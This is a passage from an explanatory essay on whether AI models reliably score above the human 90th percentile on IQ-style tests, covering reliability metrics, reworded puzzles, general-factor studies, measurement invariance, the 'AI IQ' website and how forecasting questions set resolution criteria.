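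Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of just answering questions, has produced a more pessimistic result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases, despite rising accuracy. One of their measures runs each task several times, finds the success rate p, and calculates

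consistency = (2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. A task that the agent completes every time scores 1, and so does a task that it fails every time. A task with a success rate of 50 percent scores 0.

On this measure, a model can become less consistent as it improves at a task. If its success rate rises from 10 to 50 percent, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If the rate then rises to 90 percent, its consistency returns to 0.64, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row has risen from one in 100,000 to 59 percent. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate consistency from success because they want to know how predictable an agent is. The chance of repeated success is more relevant to whether a model exceeds a cut-off every time.

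### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind report, is the most detailed study of whether models repeatedly answer easy questions correctly. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

To build Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind researchers used social media posts that showed chatbots failing at simple tasks to define narrow skills, such as counting objects or following an instruction not to do something. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three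 of four human raters also had to get it right. Each remaining question became a family of four, with three variations that changed the wording, objects or layout but kept the logic.

A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent of questions correct on a single attempt and credit for 92.4 percent of families. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on families, although all five solved every family at least once. The weakest of the 18 models got credit for 18.6 percent.

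These figures also show that most of Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. If the errors had been scattered at random, Astra would have got all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶, or 70 percent, of families. If they had all been in families where it got every answer wrong, the figure would have been 97.8 percent. The actual figure, 92.4 percent, is nearer the second. A calculation that treated every answer as independent would therefore have underestimated Astra's reliability.

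The exam's standard is far stricter than a percentile cut-off. A model with a 97.8 percent chance of answering each of 35 questions correctly would get all of them right only 46 percent of the time, but would almost never score below 25. A model can therefore make occasional silly mistakes and still exceed the 90th percentile every time it takes the test.

The exam also doesn't cover the abilities that matter most for the question. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Kelly and colleagues planned a category for analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", which is close to what a matrix puzzle tests, but the final exam has no questions in that category. The exam came out nearly 11 months after the later of the two deadlines. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*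 describes significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months, so the best models of 2025 would probably have done worse.

### Mistakes by the model and mistakes in the test

A model's answer may be marked wrong because the test itself contains an error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving, often at 90 to 95 percent. Many researchers had assumed that the remaining errors came from faulty questions. The team gave each question to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. Some of these questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others were contradictory, such as a problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

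On one set of simple arithmetic problems, removing or correcting the faulty questions cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. Faults also affect scores on short IQ tests. One wrong entry in the answer key of a 35-question test lowers a perfect solver's score by about three IQ points.

But the models still made some real mistakes. The December 2024 version of o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made 13 errors on 2,752 cleaned text questions, and GPT-4o made 65. One question that most models failed describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it" got full of ink. Those models answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee.

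Some of the errors were highly repeatable. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often divided correctly and then added one anyway. In one problem, students needed exactly 737 buses, and the model reached that number but answered 738 on the grounds that a fraction of a bus can't exist. Testers also have to vary the question, because repeating it may not reveal a weakness that depends on its form. The model could give the same wrong answer each time, or the same right answer if that version doesn't trigger the mistake.

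Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models were generally also more reliable. This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues' findings because the two teams measured different things. Vendrow's team counted wrong answers to easy questions, so any gain in accuracy counts as a gain in reliability. Rabanser's team tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, on tasks with many steps.

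### Reworded questions

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule or only the usual form of a puzzle by changing the question but keeping its logic the same. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several types of analogy problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated three of the experiments and then altered the problems.

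One kind of problem asks, for example, what i j k l becomes if a b c d becomes a b c e. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote such problems for made-up alphabets. If e and m trade places, m follows d and e follows l, so a b c d becomes a b c m and i j k l becomes i j k e. The rule is the same, but a solver who relies on the ordinary alphabet gets it wrong. Other versions replaced the alphabet with a row of symbols.

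Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent of the simplest problems right, GPT-3 got 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell sharply with the new ones, especially with symbols. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so the instructions don't seem to have been the problem. The comparison is less informative on the hardest problems, because people got only 26 percent right and GPT-4 got 20 percent.

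Lewis and Mitchell's second experiment, which is closer to an IQ test, used matrix puzzles made of digits, with a blank in the bottom-right corner. In one variant the blank could be anywhere in the grid, and in another, symbols replaced the digits.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 beat the average person by nearly 10 percentage points on the original puzzles but was 29 points behind when the blank was moved. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded version by accuracy on the original, capped at 1. If moving the blank counts as rewording, GPT-4 scores 0.59 and people score 1.

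The symbols are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the models had memorised patterns of digits. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had also invented the digit puzzles for their study, and *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), a reply to an earlier critique, argues that success on them therefore can't be mere imitation of training data. That argument still stands for the original puzzles. The models had trouble with changes to the layout. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so it can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the pattern, but to fill a blank in the middle it has to work backwards from later cells. A reasoning model could do that in its intermediate text, but Lewis and Mitchell didn't test reasoning models, and they told the models they did test to give only the answer, as briefly as possible.

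The order of the answers also affected accuracy. In a test from the 2023 study, GPT-4 had to choose which of two short stories was the better analogy to a third. It chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found strong order effects in their own tests of GPT models, but not in people.

Results for other models from 2024 are mixed. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the altered alphabets and found that its accuracy also fell as the alphabet departed further from its normal order. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies that depend on word meanings, but GPT-4 and the largest Llama model did not. None of these is a reasoning model.

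Stronger models are less affected by changes to the prompt, and their LSAT scores barely changed across three different prompts. Humanity's First Exam varies the questions themselves, and Astra got every answer right in more than 90% of the question families. The sharp drops of 2024 are therefore weak evidence about the leading models at the end of 2025, although nobody seems to have repeated the moved-blank experiment on them.

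### How consistent people are

One reply is that people are inconsistent too, and measurement theory supports this. If two equivalent versions of a test correlate at 0.90 and scores follow a bell curve, only about 69 percent of the people who exceed the 90th percentile on one version also exceed it on the other. The rest fall below it without any change in ability, mostly because they were only just above it the first time. A model that passes three sittings out of four is about as consistent as people in the top tenth, so requiring it to pass every sitting would set a standard that most of them could not meet.

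People also make mistakes on easy questions. Faisal reports that the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, seven points below Astra. The raters' errors can't all be due to unfair questions, since an original question stayed in the exam only if most raters answered it correctly. If their errors were random, they would get all 16 answers right in only 21 percent of families. The true figure is probably much higher, because people, like models, tend to fail repeatedly on the same things. A fair comparison would require the raters to take the exam four times.

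This reply is weaker for reworded questions. People's accuracy on digit matrices stayed between 70 and 77 percent in every version Lewis and Mitchell tested, while GPT-4's fell by 33 points when the blank moved. People's accuracy did drop substantially on some of the harder letter problems when symbols replaced letters. Each person saw only one version of the matrices, so the experiment shows that the group's average was stable but can't show whether each individual's score would be.

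Even the average human score can depend on who takes the test. On the simplest letter problems in their original form, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants outscored the university students in the 2023 study. A model that beats one sample of people may not beat another on the same test.

### Many tests and many models

In the broadest sense, "reliably" means that models generally exceed the 90th percentile across tests. Models did not meet this standard in 2024, and most did not in 2025, because performance varied widely between models, between words and images, and between verbal and visual abilities.

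Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose that 20 models all have a long-run average of 115 on a test with a standard error of 4.7. Each has a 19 percent chance of scoring above the 90th percentile, 119.2, on one sitting. The chance that at least one does is 98 percent, even though all their long-run averages are below it. With a cut-off of 127, the chance falls to about 11 percent. A tester can remove most of the remaining luck by giving the highest-scoring model a second, equivalent test and counting only that result.

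The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored much higher with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecasting question that requires reliable performance must therefore specify the setup as well as the number of sittings, tests and models.

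## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Even a model that passes an IQ test every time might do so for reasons that have little to do with what the test measures in people. A test is valid if it measures the ability its designers intended, and many researchers doubt that IQ tests are valid for machines. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and because scores predict outcomes outside the test, such as performance at work.
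2. These are facts about people, and they need not hold for machines.
3. A machine at the 90th percentile may therefore lack other abilities that a person at the 90th percentile usually has.

There is strong evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people at the 90th percentile on one (z = 1.28) average z = 0.64 on the other, which is the 74th percentile. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, the single dimension that best accounts for differences in people's scores across many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes this factor as a strong predictor of job performance, education and health.

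### Measurement invariance

To read a machine's score as we would a person's, we need the test to have measurement invariance. This means that takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score, given ability and group) = P(score, given ability).

An English vocabulary test fails this condition if it compares native speakers with recent immigrants. An immigrant may be as good at learning words as a native speaker but have had less time to encounter English ones.

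In a simple version of the idea,

score = a + b × ability + error.

Here a is the expected score of a test-taker with the average person's ability, and b is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. Invariance requires a and b to be the same for people and machines. On the WAIS-IV's digit subtests, a is probably higher for a language model because it still has the digits in its prompt.

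Single questions can also break the condition by unintentionally favouring one group, which Ye and colleagues call by its standard name, differential item functioning. A picture puzzle may be easy for anyone who can see it but hard for a model that misreads the shapes, even if the model could work out the rule. Ye and colleagues also raise the more basic problem of construct equivalence, which is whether a concept such as intelligence means the same thing for a model as for a person.

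*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* attempts to put people and AI models on one scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, but a single scale gives each benchmark one difficulty, so it can't show a benchmark as easier than another for people but harder for models. The analysis therefore also includes a version with four separate scales for different skills.

### A program that passed IQ tests

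The best-known example of a machine with a misleading IQ is a small program written as an undergraduate project at Monash University in Australia. Sanghi and Dowe described it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003). *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012) reports that the program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and that it scored above the human average of 100 on some tests.

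The program handled a few common types of question. For number series, it checked a list of possible rules, such as adding a fixed amount (5, 9, 13, 17), multiplying by a fixed amount (2, 6, 18, 54), or adding the previous two numbers (2, 3, 5, 8, 13). For puzzles in which letters must complete two words at once, it searched its word list. On every other type of question, including matrices, it scored the same as random guessing would. *AI Evaluation* (2014) calls this a "big-switch" approach, because the program identifies the type of question and switches to the matching routine.

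The example proves that a machine can beat the average person on some IQ tests without general intelligence. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that these tests assume the taker isn't just a collection of specialised routines for common IQ questions. That assumption fails for this program, but it holds for every person, so test designers never had to check it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) adds that these tests weren't derived from a formal definition of intelligence, which makes it hard to say what a machine's score on them measures.

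But the example doesn't prove that language models work this way. Sanghi and Dowe's program could only answer the questions its routines covered, while a chatbot can also write essays, translate and program. The program also scored above 100 on only some tests, which is far from scoring above 119 on most of them. One response to such programs is to demand success on every established intelligence test, a standard that *Tests of Machine Intelligence* attributes to Bringsjord and Schimanski and that Sanghi and Dowe's program would fail.

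Language models may learn habits that only work for familiar types of question. GPT-4 did much worse on digit matrices when the blank was in a different position, which suggests that its original score partly measured how well it knew the usual layout.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed ruling out such preparation by having experts on human intelligence write new IQ tests. Programmers could supply data and algorithms for the tests afterwards in the easier version of his challenge, but in the harder version the computer would have to rely on what it already had. Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern language models meet the harder version to some extent, since developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks they report.

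*AI Evaluation* points out that Detterman's plan would let the experts pick "machine-unfriendly" tests. The choice of tests can also favour machines. The models of 2024 would have looked brilliant on a battery of only verbal tests and severely impaired on a battery of only visual ones.

### Whether abilities correlate across models

Researchers can now test the premise that machines' abilities need not correlate, because there are hundreds of models to compare. Ilić and Gignac collected scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for 591 language models on 12 tests. The tests covered school mathematics, reading, common sense and subjects such as law and medicine. In one common-sense question, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model has to identify which of the two places is small.

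All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. These results suggest that a high rank on one test predicts a high rank on another even more strongly among models than among people.

Some of the difference comes from the tests themselves. Random error weakens correlations, and half of the tests had more than 500 questions, which left very little random error in their scores. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also quite similar. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and none used figure matrices. But similarity can't account for the whole difference, since even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

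Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac had earlier helped to define intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, and a question isn't novel to a model that has trained on many like it. Suppose one model trains on twice as much text as another, including more algebra, history and medicine. It will probably do better in all three subjects, which produces a general factor even if the two are equally good at solving unfamiliar problems. Most of the 12 tests involve school mathematics or factual knowledge, so they can't separate the two explanations.

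Krakauer also cautions that any two tests will correlate if the sample of models covers several years, because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Shoe size and vocabulary similarly correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variation. After he removed the trend over time, that dimension still accounted for 77 percent, so progress over time explains only part of the pattern.

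The general factor may have become weaker since developers introduced reasoning models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's main dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among later ones. But the last group contains only four models, too few to confirm a change. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in a much larger sample of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

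Other analyses also find a strong general factor, but it does not explain all the variation in scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fits a set of popular benchmarks, although models that are unusually good at predicting everyday events tend to be worse than expected at avoiding popular misconceptions. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. The number of factors varies with the sample. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found an average correlation of only 0.56 and separate factors for reasoning and language modelling.

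### Why there is a general factor

A general factor doesn't show that one underlying ability causes all the scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether the general factor in human test scores causes those scores or just summarizes them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Both explanations predict nearly the same benchmark scores, but only the deep one predicts that the best models will also do well on a test no developer has prepared for.

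Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent explanation. The general dimension accounted for about half of the variation. The next dimension distinguished models that are good at using a computer to carry out tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

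Even with a deep general factor, a machine's percentile wouldn't mean what a person's does. Correlations across models show how models rank against one another, not against people. Suppose that, in the formula for invariance, b is the same for models and people, but a is 130 for models on a verbal test and 70 on a visual one. The two tests would correlate as strongly among models as among people. Yet a model with the average person's ability would be at the 98th percentile on the verbal test and the 2nd on the visual one. Several 2024 models had profiles much like this on the WAIS-IV. So the research contradicts the suggestion that machines' abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't contradict the conclusion of the validity argument.

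### Ability scales without a comparison group

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks, because it relies on differences between test takers. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative, says this causes some of the disagreement about the number of factors, since each study analyses a different generation of models.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) instead uses 18 abilities chosen in advance, including reasoning, comprehension, attention and several kinds of knowledge. A language model uses written descriptions of each level to rate how much of each ability a question requires. The researchers then measure how often the model being tested succeeds at each level. The resulting profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

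Such profiles bear on the predictive part of the validity argument. The researchers used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly on benchmarks that were not used to train the predictor. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher probability of success to the one it got right about 85 percent of the time. The figure for o1 was 81 percent, and chance would be 50 percent. A model's test results can therefore predict its performance elsewhere, but these predictions came from a detailed profile rather than a human percentile.

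The ADeLe Team used the same method to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were intended to measure with those they actually measured. The best had a validity of 40 percent, and nine had zero, including versions of the LSAT and SAT. These results depend on the team's own definitions of the abilities. They also apply to the tests as AI benchmarks, so they don't show that the LSAT is a poor test for people applying to law school.

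### The "AI IQ" website

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, created AI IQ, the website that estimates models' IQs from AI benchmarks. VentureBeat describes how it worked in May 2026. The site groups 12 benchmarks into four kinds of reasoning: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic. A curve converts each benchmark score into an IQ, and the overall figure is

IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4.

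Shea set the curves by hand and gave a lower maximum to benchmarks he considers easy or prone to contamination. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups. Missing results lower its IQ, so its IQ could rise simply because someone tested it on more benchmarks.

Supporters found the site easier to follow than long tables of benchmark results. Critics objected that a single number doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. One pointed out that GPT-5.5, which has the highest IQ on the site, fails half the time on a test called ClockBench. Another complained that Shea hadn't explained how he made or checked the curves. The site lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but it doesn't publish the raw data or the exact formulas.

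The hand-made curves are the more serious problem for a question about percentiles. To find the benchmark score that matches an IQ of 130, researchers would have to give the benchmark to a representative sample of people. Some of these benchmarks are also too hard for most people. Nearly all adults would presumably score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so a model that solved a few would be above the 99th percentile.

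The site's figures for older models can differ widely from results on human tests. The site gives GPT-4 Turbo a score near 75 in October 2023, below about 95 percent of people. On the WAIS-IV, GPT-4 Turbo scored at or above the 99th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, but at the bottom of the scale for perceptual reasoning.

Epoch AI publishes an index whose values also look like IQs but aren't based on human scores. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. Epoch AI says a value on its own is an abstract number. The table compares three models on Epoch AI's index, AI IQ and the Mensa Norway quiz (as Tracking AI reported it in April 2026).

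| Model | Epoch index | AI IQ | Mensa quiz in words | Mensa quiz in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (Thinking version on the quiz) | 156 | 131 | 133 | 139 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155 | 131 | 141 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 129 | 130 | 82 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are almost tied on both benchmark scales, but GPT-5.4 scores 57 points higher on the picture quiz. Between two people, a 57-point gap on one test would imply an average gap of about 28 points on another test that correlates with it at 0.5. The gap between these models on AI IQ is two points. Nearly everyone who takes the quiz can see the shapes clearly, so people's scores mostly reflect reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6's score probably reflects how well it reads pictures, which is a kind of difference that measurement invariance rules out.

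*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. AI IQ's rise of 60 points in 30 months is therefore a poor measure of the speed of progress. This problem doesn't affect the 90th-percentile question, because a percentile depends only on who scores higher than whom.

### If only the scores count

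One reply to the validity objection is that the forecasting question is only about whether models outscore nine people in ten, not whether they are intelligent. A forklift can lift more than nine in ten people can, even though it has no muscles. On this view, validity affects how to interpret a yes but doesn't change the answer.

If the question specifies a test, a format and a norm group, it can be answered without settling what intelligence is. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 135 on Mensa Norway's picture quiz in December 2025, which is above the quiz's 90th percentile regardless of what produced the score.

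But few people would accept the reply in full, because it would let a model pass by memorising the quiz's answer key. The usual reason for disqualifying such a model is that recalling an answer isn't the ability the quiz is meant to measure, which is an argument about validity. Anyone who prefers private tests has therefore already accepted part of the objection.

The choice of format raises the same problem, and forecasters can't tell from the scores which format is right. A forecaster who treats the quiz as a measure of reasoning might accept Claude Opus 4.6's passing score on the verbal version, while one who wants the conditions that people faced would use its failing score on the image version.

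If "reliably" means across most tests, validity also affects how much evidence is needed to answer yes. A psychologist who knows someone's scores on a few subtests can make a reasonable guess about the rest. Nobody has shown that models' percentiles relative to humans correlate across different kinds of tests, so a forecaster needs a model's results on each test and can't estimate them from its matrix reasoning score.

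The objection matters most when someone uses a test score to make a decision. An employer who prefers applicants above the 90th percentile relies on evidence that human employees with high scores tend to do better at work. That evidence may not apply to a language model, so an employer considering one would learn more by trying it on the job's tasks.

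## How forecasting questions set their rules

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares these criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the written text whenever they can, because two people who reasonably read the same text differently would be forecasting different events.

The general meaning of the 90th-percentile question is clear, but its wording is too loose for it to be settled objectively. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions proto-questions. It describes a system in which AI agents rewrite proto-questions, then check separately whether the wording is unambiguous and whether anyone will be able to look up the answer. Only 1,499 of 14,073 rewritten questions passed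 these and other checks.

Loose wording also makes the forecasts themselves hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a model will pass a public test, gives it a 40 percent chance on a private one, and thinks the judge is equally likely to use either. The forecast is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Someone else might also forecast 70 percent because they are sure the judge will use the private test and are more optimistic about the models. The two forecasts match, although the forecasters disagree about both the models and the judge.

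### What the criteria have to specify

| The criteria must specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Test and version | Raven's matrices have coloured, standard and advanced versions for different groups |
| Norm table | GPT-4's bar exam score was at about the 90th percentile in February and the 68th in July |
| Format | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 130 on Mensa Norway's quiz in words and 82 in images |
| Time and tools | People get 25 minutes for that quiz, and they can't write a program to solve it |
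| Number of sittings | A model can pass one sitting in five and fail the other four |
| Eligible models | In April 2026, 8 of 18 models exceeded the cut-off on the quiz in words |
| Deadline | OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 during 2025 |
| Source of the result | A contest's winning score can be far below the best score on the same test |
| What happens if nobody runs the test | There appear to be no WAIS index scores for models from late 2025 |

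The rule for untested models is easy to forget. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of passing if tested, but only a 30 percent chance of being tested. If an untested model counts as a no, the right forecast is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent. If the platform cancels the question when there is no test, the right forecast is 80 percent.

Missing data is a common problem. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their questions, and three couldn't be settled because the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the figures. The researchers estimate that Metaculus has cancelled about 8 percent of its questions.

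Metaculus has two labels for questions it can't settle. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question was wrong. Forecasters get no score in either case. A question's author can make these outcomes less likely by naming a second source. Polymarket Guide's *Potential Solutions* describes a "data availability clause", under which preliminary results might count if official ones don't appear within 24 hours.

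*In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) has one of the more complete sets of criteria. It is a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The market covers GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which human experts average about 65 percent. A system needs 426 correct answers. It must work without human help, even when it chooses to use a calculator or write code, and the result must appear in a paper or on a public leaderboard. If nobody verifies a passing score by 1 January 2030, the market resolves "Not Applicable".

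Even these criteria have gaps. They require 95 percent "average accuracy" but don't specify how many runs to average. The answer is the first year in which all the conditions hold, so under a literal reading, a December 2026 run that a leaderboard verifies the following January would count for 2027.

### Questions about IQ scores

No published question seems to use the exact wording of the 90th-percentile question, but two on Metaculus come close. The first, *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher*, opened on 5 March 2020 and specifies "a Mensa admission test". The 98th percentile is an IQ of about 131. The word "admission" excludes Mensa Norway's online quiz, which is only for practice. The question was still open in July 2025, three months after o3 scored 136 on that quiz.

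The same word means that a Mensa branch would have to agree to test a chatbot, since Mensa gives its admission tests to people who want to join. A model could be capable of passing for years without anyone letting it try. The question stays open until the end of 2099. Its title doesn't specify which admission test counts, or whether someone may describe the pictures to the model.

Metaculus' *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ*, which opened on 30 March 2025, can be resolved without Mensa's cooperation. Its full title requires "a test not in the training data set", which addresses contamination. In practice this favours private tests, because developers seldom disclose their training data. But a forecaster still has to guess whether a close copy of a published puzzle would count as being in the data.

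The title also doesn't specify the IQ scale. Some older scales, such as Cattell's, have a standard deviation of 24 instead of 15, so a score of 130 is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 89th percentile instead of about the 98th.

Requiring a model to exceed 130, rather than just reach it, could change the date the question resolves. The highest score on Tracking AI's private test by spring 2026 was exactly 130, which would not count, but GPT-5.6 scored 136 that July. Since the question is about the first model to succeed, one lucky sitting by any model could settle it.

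The Metaculus question *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test* (isinlor, 2020) set its threshold as a percentage of tasks instead of a percentile, so it didn't need norms. It opened a day after the Mensa question and resolved yes on 11 May 2020. A percentage of tasks is easy to check, but it doesn't show how a system compares with people.

### Fewer than ten SAT exams

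A much more popular Metaculus question uses the SAT as part of a definition of general AI. In the original criteria, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a word such as "it" refers to.
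3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT.
4. Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The SAT clause specifies the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, ranks the system against that year's students, and gives 600 as the score needed in 2016. The system must work from images of the exam pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but can include other mathematics problems that are arguably distinct from the SAT. The clause doesn't specify a time limit or a number of attempts.

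The criteria describe all four conditions as things a typical college-educated person could easily do. But three out of four SAT takers score below the 75th percentile, so the SAT condition is stricter than that description implies.

GPT-4 had the required score by March 2023, when OpenAI reported that it scored at the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics. It is unclear whether it met the rest of the clause, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, but a model trained on so much online text has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Traders discussing Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* made the same point, and one doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data just to satisfy Metaculus.

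Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, nevertheless counted the SAT condition as met and considered only the Atari game unfinished, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That is reasonable if the condition is a rough measure of mathematical ability, but hard to defend if its terms must be met exactly. The limit on training data was meant to exclude memorised answers, but it also made the condition almost impossible for outsiders to check.

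*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) can resolve after a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers, so a company could settle the question without publishing its training data. The question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide disputes by majority vote. Metaculus later changed the title to refer to a "weakly general" system. In October 2025, the question was still open, with a scheduled resolution date of 2200.

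Metaculus also has a stronger version of the question, which includes a two-hour Turing test with deliberately difficult questions. Longterm Wiki reproduces a clause under which a single success is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. A lucky result could therefore count, so this rule wouldn't suit a question about reliability.

### A benchmark with more than one top score

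ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the benchmark and holds an annual contest on it. Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the score of the entry that won the contest's top-score prize. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent at a cost of 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The market resolved no on 5 December 2025.

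Commercial models had already done much better. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists two of Google's models at 31.1 and 45.1 percent. According to IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2*, on 5 December, the day the market resolved, ARC Prize reported a verified score of 54 percent for a system from the company Poetiq.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% |
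| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% |
| Poetiq's system | 54% |

The market would have resolved yes if it had counted any system that ARC Prize verified in 2025. If it had counted only commercial models used without extra software, the answer would have been no in November but yes by the end of December, because GPT-5.2 also passed 50 percent in December. One trader wondered whether Manifold might reopen the market for GPT-5.2, but the model's score was irrelevant under the written rule.

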